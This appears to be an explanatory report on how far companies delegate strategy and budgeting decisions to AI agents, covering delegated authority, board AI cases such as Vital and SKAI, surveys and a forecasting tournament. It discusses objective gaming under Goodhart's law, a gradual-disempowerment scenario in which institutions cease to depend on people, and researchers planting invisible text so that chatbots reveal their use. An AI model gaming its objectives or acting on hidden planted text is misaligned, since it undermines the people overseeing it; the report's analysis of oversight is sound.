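# AI agents in corporate strategy and budgeting: oversight, accountability and human decision rights

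## What would it mean for AI to take part in strategy and budgeting?

Corporate strategy is the set of choices that commit a company to a long-term position, such as which markets to enter, what to build or buy, and what to give up. Budgeting turns those choices into yearly sums of money for particular teams and projects. Capital allocation, the division of a company's money among its units, projects and reserves, is part of both. Because strategic decisions commit resources and are expensive to reverse, companies subject them to committee review, limits and formal approval.

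Computers have long done the arithmetic for strategy and budgeting, but AI agents can do more. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools, such as a planning system or a ledger. Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to predict and produce language. Agents can draft strategic options, simulate how customers or rivals might respond, and move money between budgets if they have access to the ledger. How far this counts as taking part in a decision depends on where the company uses the agent's output in its decision procedure.

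### Who decides what

A large company spreads its decisions over several layers. Shareholders own it but keep few decisions for themselves, usually votes on board members, the auditor, mergers and new share issues, as the economists Fama and Jensen observed in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983). They leave the rest to a board of directors. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes principles of corporate governance, lists among the board's tasks guiding strategy, reviewing annual budgets and business plans, overseeing major capital spending and acquisitions, and choosing, monitoring and if necessary replacing the chief executive. (Some countries split the job between a supervisory board of non-executives and a management board of executives.)

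A company's board delegates day-to-day management to the chief executive, as at the insurer Utmost Life and Pensions (2024), where the board retains approval of the business plan and the annual operating and capital budgets. Below the chief executive, the finance chief assembles and monitors the budget, and the business units, which know their own customers and costs, request money. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* describes a similar traditional pattern for investment, in which lower-level managers start projects and headquarters selects among them.

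*Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms* (Graham, Harvey and Puri, 2015), which surveyed more than 1,000 chief executives and finance chiefs, reports that most companies divide funds among their units by four criteria: net present value (what a project's future cash is worth today, less its cost), the timing of the cash, the reputation of the manager who is asking, and senior management's "gut feel". An AI that ranks projects by net present value therefore takes over only part of the decision. The survey also found that chief executives share authority least over mergers and acquisitions, and that they delegate more when the firm is large or complex and less when they know a project especially well.

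### How a budget comes about

Most large corporations run an annual cycle in which they refresh the strategy, then write a financial plan for the next three to seven years, and then set a highly detailed budget for the first of those years, as McKinsey's *Keep calm and allocate capital* describes. The business units supply most of the numbers. According to *The Essential CFO*, each unit forecasts how the current year will end, uses recent trends to estimate a "business-as-usual" level for the next year, and then adds its plans. The finance team merges the units' budgets, compares the total with the top-down targets, and works out a base, a best and a worst case. The budget then goes through rounds of review with the unit heads, the finance chief and the chief executive before it reaches the board. The board may not change any numbers but will challenge the assumptions, according to *How FP&A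 teams build budgets*, from the trade site Finance Alliance.

During the year, finance compares what each unit earns and spends with the budget. The difference is called a variance, and a large one prompts an explanation and sometimes a revision. Revising is slow. McKinsey, which sells advice on budgeting, calls the usual process muddled and rigid, with months of iteration and too little room to shift resources during the year. Many companies add a rolling forecast, which always looks a fixed number of quarters ahead, even past the end of the year. They seldom drop the annual budget, though. PwC's *Realizing the value of budgeting and forecasting* explains that companies use it for management control and tie bonuses to it. An AI that moves money from one unit to another mid-year may therefore also change the targets that determine somebody's pay.

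### The schedule of delegated authority

A company's schedule of delegated authority sets out how authority passes from the board to the person who signs an invoice. It is a table of decisions that shows who may approve each one and up to what amount. Decision rights, meaning the authority to propose, approve, carry out or check a kind of decision, are mostly written down in this table.

The Post Office's *Delegated Authorities* (2024) sets out who can approve spending at a state-owned British company. The chief executive may approve operating spending of up to £5 million and may delegate smaller limits to subordinates. Above £5 million, a spending committee can send a request to the executive group, which can send it to the board for approval. A transaction of more than £50 million that lies outside both the ordinary course of business and the agreed strategic plan also needs the consent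 of the government department that holds the shares. The table of limits uses "approve" for final authorisation and "approve for recommendation" for the power to stop a request or send it to the next stage, but not to authorise the spending.

Some of the limits depend on purpose as well as size. One Post Office committee may approve spending on change projects up to £5 million, but only for initiatives already in the executive group's quarterly investment plan. A company would have to write similar limits for an AI agent, with a cap on the amount and a list of permitted purposes.

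The matters a board reserves for itself are at the top of the structure. Mitie's *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* (2025) covers the commercial strategy, the annual budget and any material change to it, the register of delegated authorities and the chief executive's own limits. It also covers any decision likely to have a material impact on the company "from any perspective". Mitie's directors must also ensure that the influence of third parties does not "compromise or override independent judgement", a clause that takes on new relevance when a supplier's AI model drafts the options. The board normally meets six times a year and can rule only on what reaches it, in the form in which it arrives.

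### What an AI agent can do in this procedure

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment, acts on it with some autonomy, and uses whatever tools its goal requires. It reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several agents that divide up a complex task and work on it together for long periods with little supervision.

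*How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that an LLM can provide information on investment strategies, while an agent can execute the trades. The paper also distinguishes the actions an agent can take, which its tools define, from its autonomy, which depends on how someone has configured the system. The same model can therefore be an adviser in one company and an operator in another, and the only difference may be that the second company has given it write access to the ledger and lets it act without waiting for human approval.

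What an AI agent can do is therefore different from what it is allowed to do, though people often confuse the two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability, and that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes that organisations assess the two separately, using capability to inform but not determine how much autonomy they allow. A company is entitled to give a highly capable system little autonomy.

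AI agents can take part in strategy and budgeting in three ways. First, they can propose options. *Beyond Black Boxes*, by Camuffo, Kazemi and Pandey, describes Aristotle, a system of specialised agents that help a strategist formulate, test and refine a theory of how a business would create value. Its designers meant it to support strategists, not replace them. Second, agents can run market simulations, which model customers, rivals or an economy to estimate what a decision would lead to. Third, they can intervene in the budget itself. An agent might only flag an overspend or recommend a transfer, or it might have the power to block a payment or move money.

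### Fama and Jensen's four steps

Fama and Jensen offer the most useful map for placing these uses. They wanted to explain why large companies survive at all when the managers who make the decisions own little of what they put at risk. ("Agent", in their vocabulary, means anybody who acts on behalf of others.) Their answer starts by cutting a decision into four steps:

- Initiation: somebody generates a proposal for using resources.
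- Ratification: somebody chooses which proposals go ahead.
- Implementation: somebody carries out the ones that passed.
- Monitoring: somebody measures how the decision-makers performed and rewards them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen call the initiation and implementation of a decision, which usually fall to the same people, decision management. They call ratification and monitoring decision control. They hypothesise that where managers do not bear a major share of the financial consequences of their decisions, the organisations that survive separate decision management from decision control, so that no individual has exclusive rights to both over the same decision. Higher levels ratify and monitor what lower levels initiate, budgeting and accounting systems constrain everyone, and a board sits at the top. Bookkeepers follow the same principle when they insist that the person who sends out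 the bills should not also record the payments.

An agent that drafts strategic options or recommends a budget transfer is initiating a decision. One that flags a problem is monitoring. An agent that blocks a payment takes part in ratification because it refuses approval, even if the company considers the block only a safety feature. An agent that moves money is implementing a decision if a person has approved that transfer. If nobody has, the agent has initiated, ratified and implemented the decision itself, leaving only monitoring for anyone else.

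Simulation is harder to place because it doesn't decide anything. It is part of initiation when a unit uses it to make the case for a project, and part of ratification when the board uses it to test that case. If a single agent does both, the board is testing a proposal with a forecast from the system that wrote the proposal, and initiation and ratification are barely separate even if the minutes record them as two steps.

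Fama and Jensen's 1983 theory concerns people, and it applies unevenly to software. An AI agent owns no shares and draws no salary, so the argument for separation applies to it at least as strongly as to a hired manager. In the theory, outside directors keep watch because their reputations suffer when control breaks down. It is not obvious what would give a monitoring model a similar incentive. Companies delegate decisions partly because detailed knowledge is scattered and hard to pass upward. An agent that reads every unit's ledger might make that knowledge easier to share, which would weaken one of the reasons for leaving the initiative with the units.

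### Two ladders

Fama and Jensen's steps locate an AI within a decision, but they don't show how hard the thinking is or how much discretion the AI has. The strategy scholars Csaszar, Lee, Zemsky and Zenger (March 2026) offer a framework for both in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, their introduction to a journal issue on the question. They adapt the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, which run from lane warnings to full autonomy. They argue that those levels mix up what the machine can do with what people let it do, so they put the two on separate scales.

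The causal ladder ranks strategic tasks by the reasoning they require. It has four levels and extends computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation.

Level 1 is predicting what will happen if things go on as they are. A company that sees sales rising can hire accordingly without knowing why they are rising. Level 2 concerns the effect of a familiar action. In the essay's example, customers of the delivery company DoorDash buy more when they have discount coupons, but a closer analysis shows that the coupons cause only some of them to buy, so DoorDash can target its campaign instead of sending coupons to everybody. At level 3 the company considers something it has never done and reasons by analogy from elsewhere. Apple inferred from its success in integrating chip design into its phones that the same approach would improve its laptops. At level 4 there is no existing model to extend,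 so the strategist has to build one, as Sam Walton did with the geography of Walmart's stores. Most of the data on whether a level 4 idea works do not exist until somebody pays to launch it.

The delegation ladder ranks arrangements by how much discretion a company grants the AI, not by depth of thought. It has four tiers. At the lowest, the AI provides informational support, like an analyst. At the second, it is a recommender, which proposes options within a frame that people have set. At the third, it is a bounded operator, which carries out recurring decisions itself within set limits, like the manager of a unit. At the highest, it is a strategic executive, which proposes or enacts major moves such as mergers, like a chief executive.

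Csaszar and colleagues keep both ladders because they do not know which will matter more. AI may gain authority as it learns to reason about causes. Or, as in speech recognition and game playing, it may get results by methods very unlike human theorising, and companies may delegate to it because of those results. They suspect that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the reasoning is deepest.

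The top tier's phrase "proposes or enacts" combines two powers that Fama and Jensen would put on different steps. A system that suggests a merger to a board, which then spends three months considering it, has less decision-making power than a bounded operator that shifts advertising money every night. The tiers make most sense as a ranking of what the AI may do without approval, with the size of the stakes assessed separately.

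### One budget decision at four tiers

A hypothetical manufacturer has a kitchen unit and a garden unit. A wet spring has hurt garden sales, while kitchen orders are running ahead of plan. At the end of May, an AI agent reads the sales and spending records and estimates that moving £2 million of advertising money from garden to kitchen would add £600,000 to the year's profit. This is level 2 work on the causal ladder because it estimates the effect of a familiar action. The estimate is the same in every row below.

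| Tier | What the agent does with the estimate | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Informational support | Reports the two trends and the likely effect of a transfer | Work out whether to act, and how |
| Recommender | Proposes the £2 million transfer, with alternatives | The finance chief approves, changes or rejects it |
| Bounded operator | Transfers the money in steps of up to £250,000, within a quarterly cap of £2 million | Set the limits, handle exceptions, audit the results |
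| Strategic executive | Resets the split of capital between the units, including whether garden keeps a budget next year | The board sets the mandate and can withdraw it |

*Can AI Do Strategy?* names four conditions that should determine which row applies, which does not depend on the quality of the analysis. The example shows that each condition has a weakness.

The company needs feedback that it can score often and credibly. Kitchen sales figures arrive every week, which is far better than waiting years to learn whether a merger worked. But nobody will ever see what garden would have sold if it had received the money, and a budget variance measures how far results were from the plan, not whether the plan was good.

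Losses need a limit because some spending can't be reversed. Unspent advertising money can go back to the garden budget in June, but not once it is committed in a signed television contract. The step limit of £250,000 applies only to each transfer, and only the quarterly cap limits the total. Eight transfers can therefore move the full £2 million without any of them looking large, and a board that has reserved "material changes" to the budget for itself may never see one.

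The company also has to define a good result. If the objective is this year's profit, the agent has an incentive to cut any spending that pays off later, including the advertising that sustains the garden brand through a dry spring. Csaszar and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They regard designing objectives that resist gaming as a central unsolved problem.

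Last, someone has to be answerable for the transfer. It has to be listed in the schedule of delegated authority and count against a person's limit, and that person needs records good enough to explain afterwards what the agent did. This is the only one of the four conditions that a company can largely meet by deciding to, because the others depend at least partly on the nature of the business.

The paper offers algorithmic trading as a precedent. Once a verified measure showed that machines traded better, competition shifted decision rights to them fairly quickly. The paper acknowledges that strategy has slower feedback, less clear causes and vaguer goals than trading, and concludes that the lack of credible tests of decision quality holds back delegation as much as any lack of capability. The argument is conceptual and describes the conditions under which delegation would be rational. A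 company with an impatient chief executive or a fast rival may well delegate before meeting any of them.

### The questions that follow

Csaszar and colleagues expect the human role to increasingly resemble governance. They call for research on override rights, escalation rules and how to hold people accountable when a recommendation comes from an opaque system. These topics become fairly specific questions when applied to a real schedule of authority.

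What is the highest tier companies have already reached, and did they choose it deliberately or end up there without deciding to? A few have announced an AI as a board member or observer, which may or may not involve any decision rights. Are the options and forecasts AI produces good enough to use when initiating proposals, and can a board rely on a simulated market when it ratifies them? Can an agent keep to a budget for a whole year as money runs down and circumstances change? Whose interests does its advice serve?

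If the finance chief approves 200 transfers a month and has never refused one, it is unclear whether this is still ratification or only paperwork. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty whatever tools they use, so somebody must work out what those duties require of a person who relied on a machine. It is also unclear whether management is separate from control when one agent proposes a decision, a second agent checks it, and both run on the same underlying model.

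## How much authority do companies give AI now, and what pushes them to give more?

Companies mostly keep AI at the two lowest tiers of delegation, informational support and recommendation. Directors use it to summarise board papers, finance teams use it to forecast, and some executive committees use it to test their plans. Few companies yet give AI a board vote or the power to move budget money without being asked. In the two best-known board cases, at a venture capital firm in Hong Kong and at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, the AI had less authority than the announcements suggested, or a different kind of authority.

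### What the surveys measure

Most sponsors of the 2026 surveys on AI in the boardroom sell software or advice to boards. Diligent, which makes software for handling board papers, surveyed US directors with the magazine Corporate Board Member, and Morrison's *AI: Growth in Directors' Use Outpacing Governance* (2026) summarises the results. OnBoard (2026), a rival vendor, ran its own survey. Lang, Lien and Timmermans (2026) worked with another vendor, Orgbrain, on *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*. Deloitte, which advises boards, produced *Board use of AI* (2026) with the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional body.

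| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent, in Morrison | 104 directors of US public companies | Whether they had used generative AI in board work in the past six months | 82% had, up from 66% in September 2025 |
| OnBoard | 531 governance professionals, up to June 2026 | Whether they use AI for board work | 92% of the directors do, up from 69% in 2025 |
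| Lang and colleagues | 777 Norwegian board members, January and February 2026 | How often they use AI tools in board work | 57% often or occasionally, another 16% experimenting |
| Deloitte | Mostly company secretaries and lawyers, for 92 public companies, March and April 2026 | Whether, to their knowledge, the board had used AI for oversight tasks in the past six months | 72% unsure; 8% named scenario analysis and 7% strategy |

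These results are compatible because a director can paste a board paper into ChatGPT at home, and the company secretary has no way of knowing. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that 49% of the directors in the Diligent survey had heard of board members using consumer AI tools for board work. More than half said their company had no guidance on this. Among the public companies in Deloitte's survey, 47% do not expressly support the use of AI in board work, but that does not mean they prevent it.

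The high figures probably also reflect who chose to answer. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents volunteered and that 57% of them use AI every day, and they treat their adoption figures as an upper bound. Only 61 people answered Deloitte's question on oversight tasks, so its 7% figure represents about four companies.

"Used AI in board work" covers everything from translating a paragraph to weighing an acquisition, so the breakdown by task is more useful than the overall figure. Nearly all the reported uses are informational support. Among the Norwegian users, 43% had used AI to draft communications and 40% to read or summarise papers in advance, but only 19% had used it for strategic scenario planning. In the Diligent survey, about 30% of directors had used AI to summarise board papers, and about 45% had used it to prepare for discussions or compare their company with its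 peers.

Lang and colleagues also asked directors which roles they would be comfortable giving to an AI. 53% chose decision support, which roughly corresponds to the recommender tier, and 13% chose decision-maker. The figure for decision-maker was about as low among those with AI training as among those without it, so the researchers infer that directors object on principle and that more training would not change their minds. That may be right, but the question measured comfort, and a director who dislikes the idea of an AI decision-maker may still follow an AI's advice every time.

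Interviews with board leaders show that an AI recommendation can influence a decision even when nobody has delegated authority to the AI. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* draws on conversations with more than 50 board leaders in 2024, very few of whom had used AI in their board duties. (INSEAD, a business school, sells a course on AI for boards.) One Austrian chair asked a language model to simulate scenarios for a proposed acquisition, which helped the board decide that the deal was too risky. A Dutch chair had a model re-examine four conclusions the board had already reached. The model's output supported three, and the directors reopened the fourth. Both uses of AI affected ratification, though few schedules of delegated authority would list either.

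The evidence on chief executives and finance teams is weaker. The consultancy BCG surveyed about 2,400 executives for its AI Radar 2026, and 42% of the chief executives said they personally use agents every week. That could include tasks as different as sorting email and pricing a merger. Fewer than a fifth of leaders ranked decision-making among their top priorities for AI investment. BCG presents this as a gap to close, and it sells an agent for that purpose. For finance teams, Bain, another consultancy, reports that 35% of companies had adopted generative AI in finance or were considering it by the end of 2024. That figure is two years old and doesn't separate companies using the technology from those only considering it.

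### What planning agents do to a budget

Bain describes how a set of agents would divide the work of forecasting and budgeting. One agent collects and cleans the sales and spending data. Another selects a forecasting model, and a third runs it to produce the forecast. The last agent sends an alert when something looks wrong, or proposes moving money from one budget to another. An analyst can ask in plain English why third-quarter revenue is going to fall, or what a 10% cut in marketing would do, and get an answer that refers to the model's assumptions.

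For the manufacturer with the wet spring, such a chain would end by proposing the £2 million transfer. The chain would therefore be a recommender, unless someone also let it write to the ledger without approval.

Bain's named examples fall short of the future it describes, in which "budgets adjust automatically". The closest is Microsoft, whose finance department uses agents to forecast, reconcile financial records, explain variances and draft reports for executives. Reconciliation that once took hours now takes minutes, though Microsoft also sells the software. The power equipment maker Eaton used Palantir's AI platform to combine data from more than 72 business systems, mainly to spot parts shortages. Hilti, the toolmaker, replaced its fixed annual budget with three rolling forecasts a year and tied bonuses to external benchmarks. It started in 2006 and people still run the process, so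 Hilti gained much of the flexibility that vendors now promise from AI without using AI.

BCG's "decision agents" support meetings where executives make decisions. Before the meeting, the agent gathers figures from the departments and writes a memo-length preliminary assessment. During the meeting, when executives change an assumption, such as a supplier's price or third-quarter demand, the agent recalculates the options while they talk. Afterwards, it turns the recommendation into a list of actions. BCG suggests starting with a single process, such as dividing up capital spending or deciding whether to enter a market.

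According to BCG, a shared set of numbers limits bias because no department can bring its own selective figures. But when sales and manufacturing bring conflicting forecasts, the committee can see that something is uncertain, and an agent that has already reconciled the forecasts may hide that uncertainty. Whoever writes the "business logic" that the agent uses to rank options also has a good deal of influence over what the committee sees first. BCG says companies should name an owner for each data set and each piece of logic.

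BCG names no clients for its agent, and neither consultancy names a company whose agent moves money between budgets without approval. Even vendors tend not to predict that agents will go beyond the recommender tier. In November 2026, the Indian news outlet Aaj Tak reported on Arist, a US start-up whose agents interview a company's employees and diagnose its problems. Arist's chief executive expects agents to recommend most large corporate changes within a few years, including layoffs and new products, while executives still make the final decision.

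### Vital, which had a veto

Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm that invests in the life sciences, announced in 2014 that an algorithm named Vital had joined its board. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that Vital would be the sixth member and vote on whether to invest in particular companies. Vital scanned a company's finances, clinical trials, patents and earlier funding rounds, though a representative of the firm conceded that it was "not what you'd call AI at this stage". It had already helped approve two investments, both in firms that used algorithms for drug research or for choosing cancer therapies.

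Möslein (2017) explains in *Robots in the Boardroom* that Vital never became a director under Hong Kong company law, that the human directors treated it as an observer, and that it did not have an equal vote on all of the firm's financial decisions. But the firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, said in a 2017 interview that the board had agreed to make no positive investment decision "without corroboration by Vital". The technology company Appier republished the interview as *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*.

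That agreement gave an observer a veto. Vital could not make the firm buy anything, and the partners could have dropped the rule at any time, but while they kept it, no investment could go ahead against Vital's output. Fama and Jensen class the power to refuse as part of ratification. The United States, Britain and Australia allow only human beings to be directors, but in Board Agenda's *No time to waste to regulate AI on the board* (2024), the governance adviser Alissa Kole worries about boards that come to rely on an AI so much that it has a de facto veto.

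Kaminskiy credited Vital with saving the fund from bankruptcy by keeping it out of "overhyped projects". Landenberger (2019), in *At the crossroads of people and technology*, found that the firm still said Vital made better decisions than its human colleagues. These are an owner's claims about its own invention. Even a system that rejected every drug candidate would look right nearly every time, because around 96% of drugs fail to get through clinical trials, according to the article that Appier republished.

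Kole was responding to a newer case. In 2024, Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company introduced an AI called Aiden Insight to its board. Aiden analyses the discussion as it happens and the minutes record its contributions, but it is a non-voting observer, as INSEAD Knowledge notes.

### SKAI, which has a vote

In September 2025, Kazakhstan's government added an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund of which it is the only shareholder. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presented it on 2 October as a "digital independent member" with voting rights, meant to make the fund's governance more transparent. SKAI is built on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and runs on a supercomputer inside the country. It draws on regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other fund records.

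The lawyer Yersain Ospanov's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) lists the powers of the board that SKAI joined. They include pricing the fund's shares, buying or selling stakes of 10% or more in other companies, and setting the terms of any borrowing worth 1% or more of the fund's equity. The first meeting with SKAI covered the fund's results for nine months of 2025 and major infrastructure projects, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*.

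By January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six meetings. The fund's director for digitalisation told reporters that each meeting has three to seven items, and that SKAI gives an opinion on every item and then votes. Like the other members, it had voted in favour of practically all of them, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). Because a vote with a near-unanimous majority doesn't change the outcome, any influence SKAI has had came through its opinions, which the human members can take into account before they vote.

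People can easily overrule SKAI. It has one of eight board seats, the prime minister chairs the board, and the government can remove any member early.

SKAI's legal status is much less secure. Under Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person may sit on a board. In its defence, the fund relied on a separate law under which the government elects the fund's directors. Ospanov replies that this provision determines who elects the directors, not who is eligible. He also notes that directors may not delegate their duties, yet a person has to upload SKAI's papers and would have to sign its ballot in a postal vote. He adds that it is unclear whether such a ballot would count towards the quorum.

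Kazakhstan's financial regulator confirmed that only a natural person can be a director of a joint-stock company, including one owned by the state. It added that an independent director must be a person with professional judgment and personal, fiduciary responsibility. An association of minority shareholders published the regulator's reply in January 2026, and the Russian news agency TASS covered it in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*.

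Samruk-Kazyna kept SKAI on its board but changed how it described SKAI's role. In 2025 the fund notified the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. The *Board of Directors* section of the fund's report for that year lists SKAI as one of eight members, but not as one of the four independent directors. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* (HKEX, 2026), a section of a draft listing document for the state railway company, which the fund owns, calls SKAI an additional member "on a pilot basis". *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (KASE, May 2026) puts the board at "eight people", including SKAI.

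SKAI's future is uncertain for reasons that may have little to do with AI. On 1 December 2026 the government appointed a new chief executive of the fund. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that on the same day the president criticised the fund's boards of directors as ineffective, and that the government has a month to prepare a package of reforms.

### The argument from competition

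Even if few companies have given AI much authority so far, the usual argument is that competition will force more of them to do so. The standard precedent is algorithmic trading.

A dealer on a stock exchange posts prices at which to buy and sell. When news moves the market, those prices are out of date until the dealer changes them. If a person takes two seconds to react and a rival's computer takes a thousandth of a second, the computer can trade against the old price, and the dealer loses money each time. The losses appear in the accounts by evening. Whatever they think of machine judgment, dealers in that position have to automate or leave the business.

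Decisions about online advertising, prices and stock levels produce results within hours or days, and a retailer that adjusts its prices every night can take customers from one that reviews them every month. If competition drives companies to delegate to AI, agents that make these decisions within set limits should appear first. AI agents that set company strategy should appear much later, except in trials where researchers let an AI run a small business.

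*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from single firms to whole societies. It notes that economies and governments have served people partly because they could not run without them. Companies need staff, who can object, delay, resign or talk to a regulator, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in most of these roles, each institution that switches gains an advantage over those that do not, and has less reason to do what people want. The effects also spread between institutions. Companies that earn their money with little human labour can lobby for rules that suit them, and a government funded by taxes on such companies depends less on taxing its citizens' wages.

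In this account, humans could lose influence even if nobody builds an AI that seeks power, and every step may look sensible to whoever takes it. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

Companies can all end up worse off by delegating to AI, even when each choice makes sense on its own. Suppose ten retailers each consider letting an agent run their budgets. Delegating earns a retailer £3 million a year, but a retailer that delegates also stops training budget managers. That shrinks the pool all ten recruit from when something goes wrong, which costs each of them £0.5 million. Whatever the other nine do, a retailer is £2.5 million better off if it delegates. If all ten delegate, each gains £3 million but loses £5 million, leaving it £2 million worse off than if none had. Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of the harm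 falls on employees and citizens, whom no board has to consult, so companies have even less reason to stop.

### What could hold delegation back

Keeping people in charge can hurt a company against its competitors only if AI's advantage shows up in results fairly soon. As Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge, strategy gives slower feedback than trading, so trading is a weak precedent for the rare, large decisions that boards reserve for themselves.

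But slow results also protect companies that delegate badly, and companies have reasons to delegate that don't depend on results, such as saving time. Among the Norwegian directors who use AI, 79% reported saving time on preparation, 36% thought their strategic thinking had improved, and 26% thought they identified risks better. A part-time director with a lot to read can find AI worth using even if it doesn't improve the board's decisions.

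Expectations are another reason. In PwC's *Board effectiveness*, a survey of executives by a firm that sells advice on the subject, 99% thought that boards should be using AI for oversight. The article *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* cites a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94% believed that AI could give better counsel than at least one of their directors. (One weak director is enough for a yes.)

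Samruk-Kazyna, a fund that manages state assets, has an AI on its board even though no rival fund competes with it for those assets. In January 2026 its then chief executive told the government that AI would take part in 70% of the fund's management decisions within two years, according to Profit.kz's *Қазақстанда ЖИ-шешімдерді өндірістік процестерге белсенді енгізуде*. Managers can meet such a target by involving AI in more decisions, whether or not it improves them.

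Companies also hold back because investors want someone to be accountable. After SKAI was appointed, minority shareholders complained and asked the prosecutor general for a legal assessment. Ospanov advised investors to seek written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision in which SKAI took part. Such promises make deals slower and more expensive. Insurers also want clear accountability, since a policy that covers directors against lawsuits has to specify whose conduct it covers.

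Owners' desire for a person's name on a decision does restrain delegation, but it may only produce signatures. A person can sign while the agent does all the work, and owners profit from delegation. The person who signs may also be poorly placed to judge the decision. INSEAD Knowledge's *Adult Supervision* surveyed directors from 83 firms in April and May 2026, and most named their own knowledge of AI as a barrier to overseeing it. More than half the firms relied on AI vendors to make up for skills they lacked.

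Law can also restrict the authority companies give machines, and trading shows both the strength and the limits of such restrictions. In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. The commission already required brokers to check orders automatically before they reached the market, and required the chief executive to certify the checks every year. It fined Knight for breaking this rule, which set limits on automated trading and made a person responsible for the checks but still allowed software to place the trades.

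Kulveit and colleagues would add that lawmakers face pressures too, since a country that restrains its companies may fear losing business to one that does not. Kazakhstan's problem is simpler, because the government is the shareholder that appointed SKAI. The country's law reserves board seats for humans, and its regulator has confirmed this, but in August 2026, seven months after the regulator's reply, Samruk-Kazyna still listed SKAI as a board member. Vital's veto would not have broken such a law, because it never depended on a board seat.

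## How good are AI's strategic options and forecasts?

Companies mostly use AI for information and recommendations, so the quality of its forecasts and advice matters most for now. The best evidence is on ranking. In late 2025, the strongest language models predicted which new products would raise the most money more accurately than managers and business-school experts who had read the same descriptions. But when researchers asked models for general strategic advice, the models recommended much the same fashionable strategies to every company. These results are compatible because ranking specific proposals and choosing a company's direction are different tasks.

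### A forecasting tournament

A model's business forecasts are hard to test because the answers may be in its training data. A correct answer about which of two products from 2019 sold better, for example, is little evidence that the model can forecast. Comparing models with experts doesn't solve the problem, because both could be wrong even where they agree. An earlier study found a correlation of about 0.52 between a language model's ratings of start-up pitches and those of venture capitalists, but it didn't establish that either set of ratings was accurate.

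Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, avoided this problem by using outcomes that nobody knew yet. They chose 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money towards products still in development. All 30 had launched after the models' training ended and were still raising money. Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, models and people predicted which projects would raise the most, and the researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive before the results were known.

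Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which described the product, the team and the risks but left out the project's name, the money raised so far and any comments from backers. Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, reversing the order of the summaries the second time because a judge may favour whichever option comes first. Each model made 870 comparisons in total. Each project appeared in 58 of them, and its number of wins determined its place in that model's ranking.

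The researchers also recruited managers online, and kept 346 after excluding people who had failed attention checks or seemed to be using AI. To detect AI use, they put invisible text in the descriptions that would make a chatbot use telltale words. Each manager judged three pairs, and together they covered all 870 pairs. Three MBA students or recent graduates with experience in fields such as venture capital and investment banking ranked all 30 projects on camera, using printed sheets.

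The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares a predicted order with the real one. It is 1 if the two orders match, 0 on average if the prediction is random, and −1 if the prediction is exactly backwards. With n projects and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences between each project's predicted and actual places. If a forecaster ranks five projects but swaps first with second and fourth with fifth, four projects are each one place out, so D is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Because the differences are squared, ranking one project twenty places too high lowers the correlation much more than ranking twenty projects one place too high.

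| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% | over 83% |
| Best expert | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| The managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest expert | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

With 30 projects, a correlation of 0.74 corresponds to a typical error of about six places. For the best expert it was about nine places, and for random guessing it would be about twelve. (The paper's introduction puts the best expert at roughly 60% of pairs, but its detailed results give 67%.)

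### How far to trust the result

The gap between Gemini and the best expert is large, but 30 projects is a small sample. Csaszar and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.063, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The evidence for a gap between Gemini and the combined managers is much stronger (p = 0.001). Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results also exaggerates the winner's skill more than picking the best of three experts does.

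The researchers repeated the exercise with 26 new projects and only models, which helps show how much of the first result was luck. GPT-5, set to think for longer, came first with 0.69, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65. GPT-5 Mini fell from 0.71 to 0.49. The task was harder because nearly a third of the projects raised less than $100, which makes their order close to arbitrary. The strongest models can do well repeatedly, but one tournament is not enough to choose between them.

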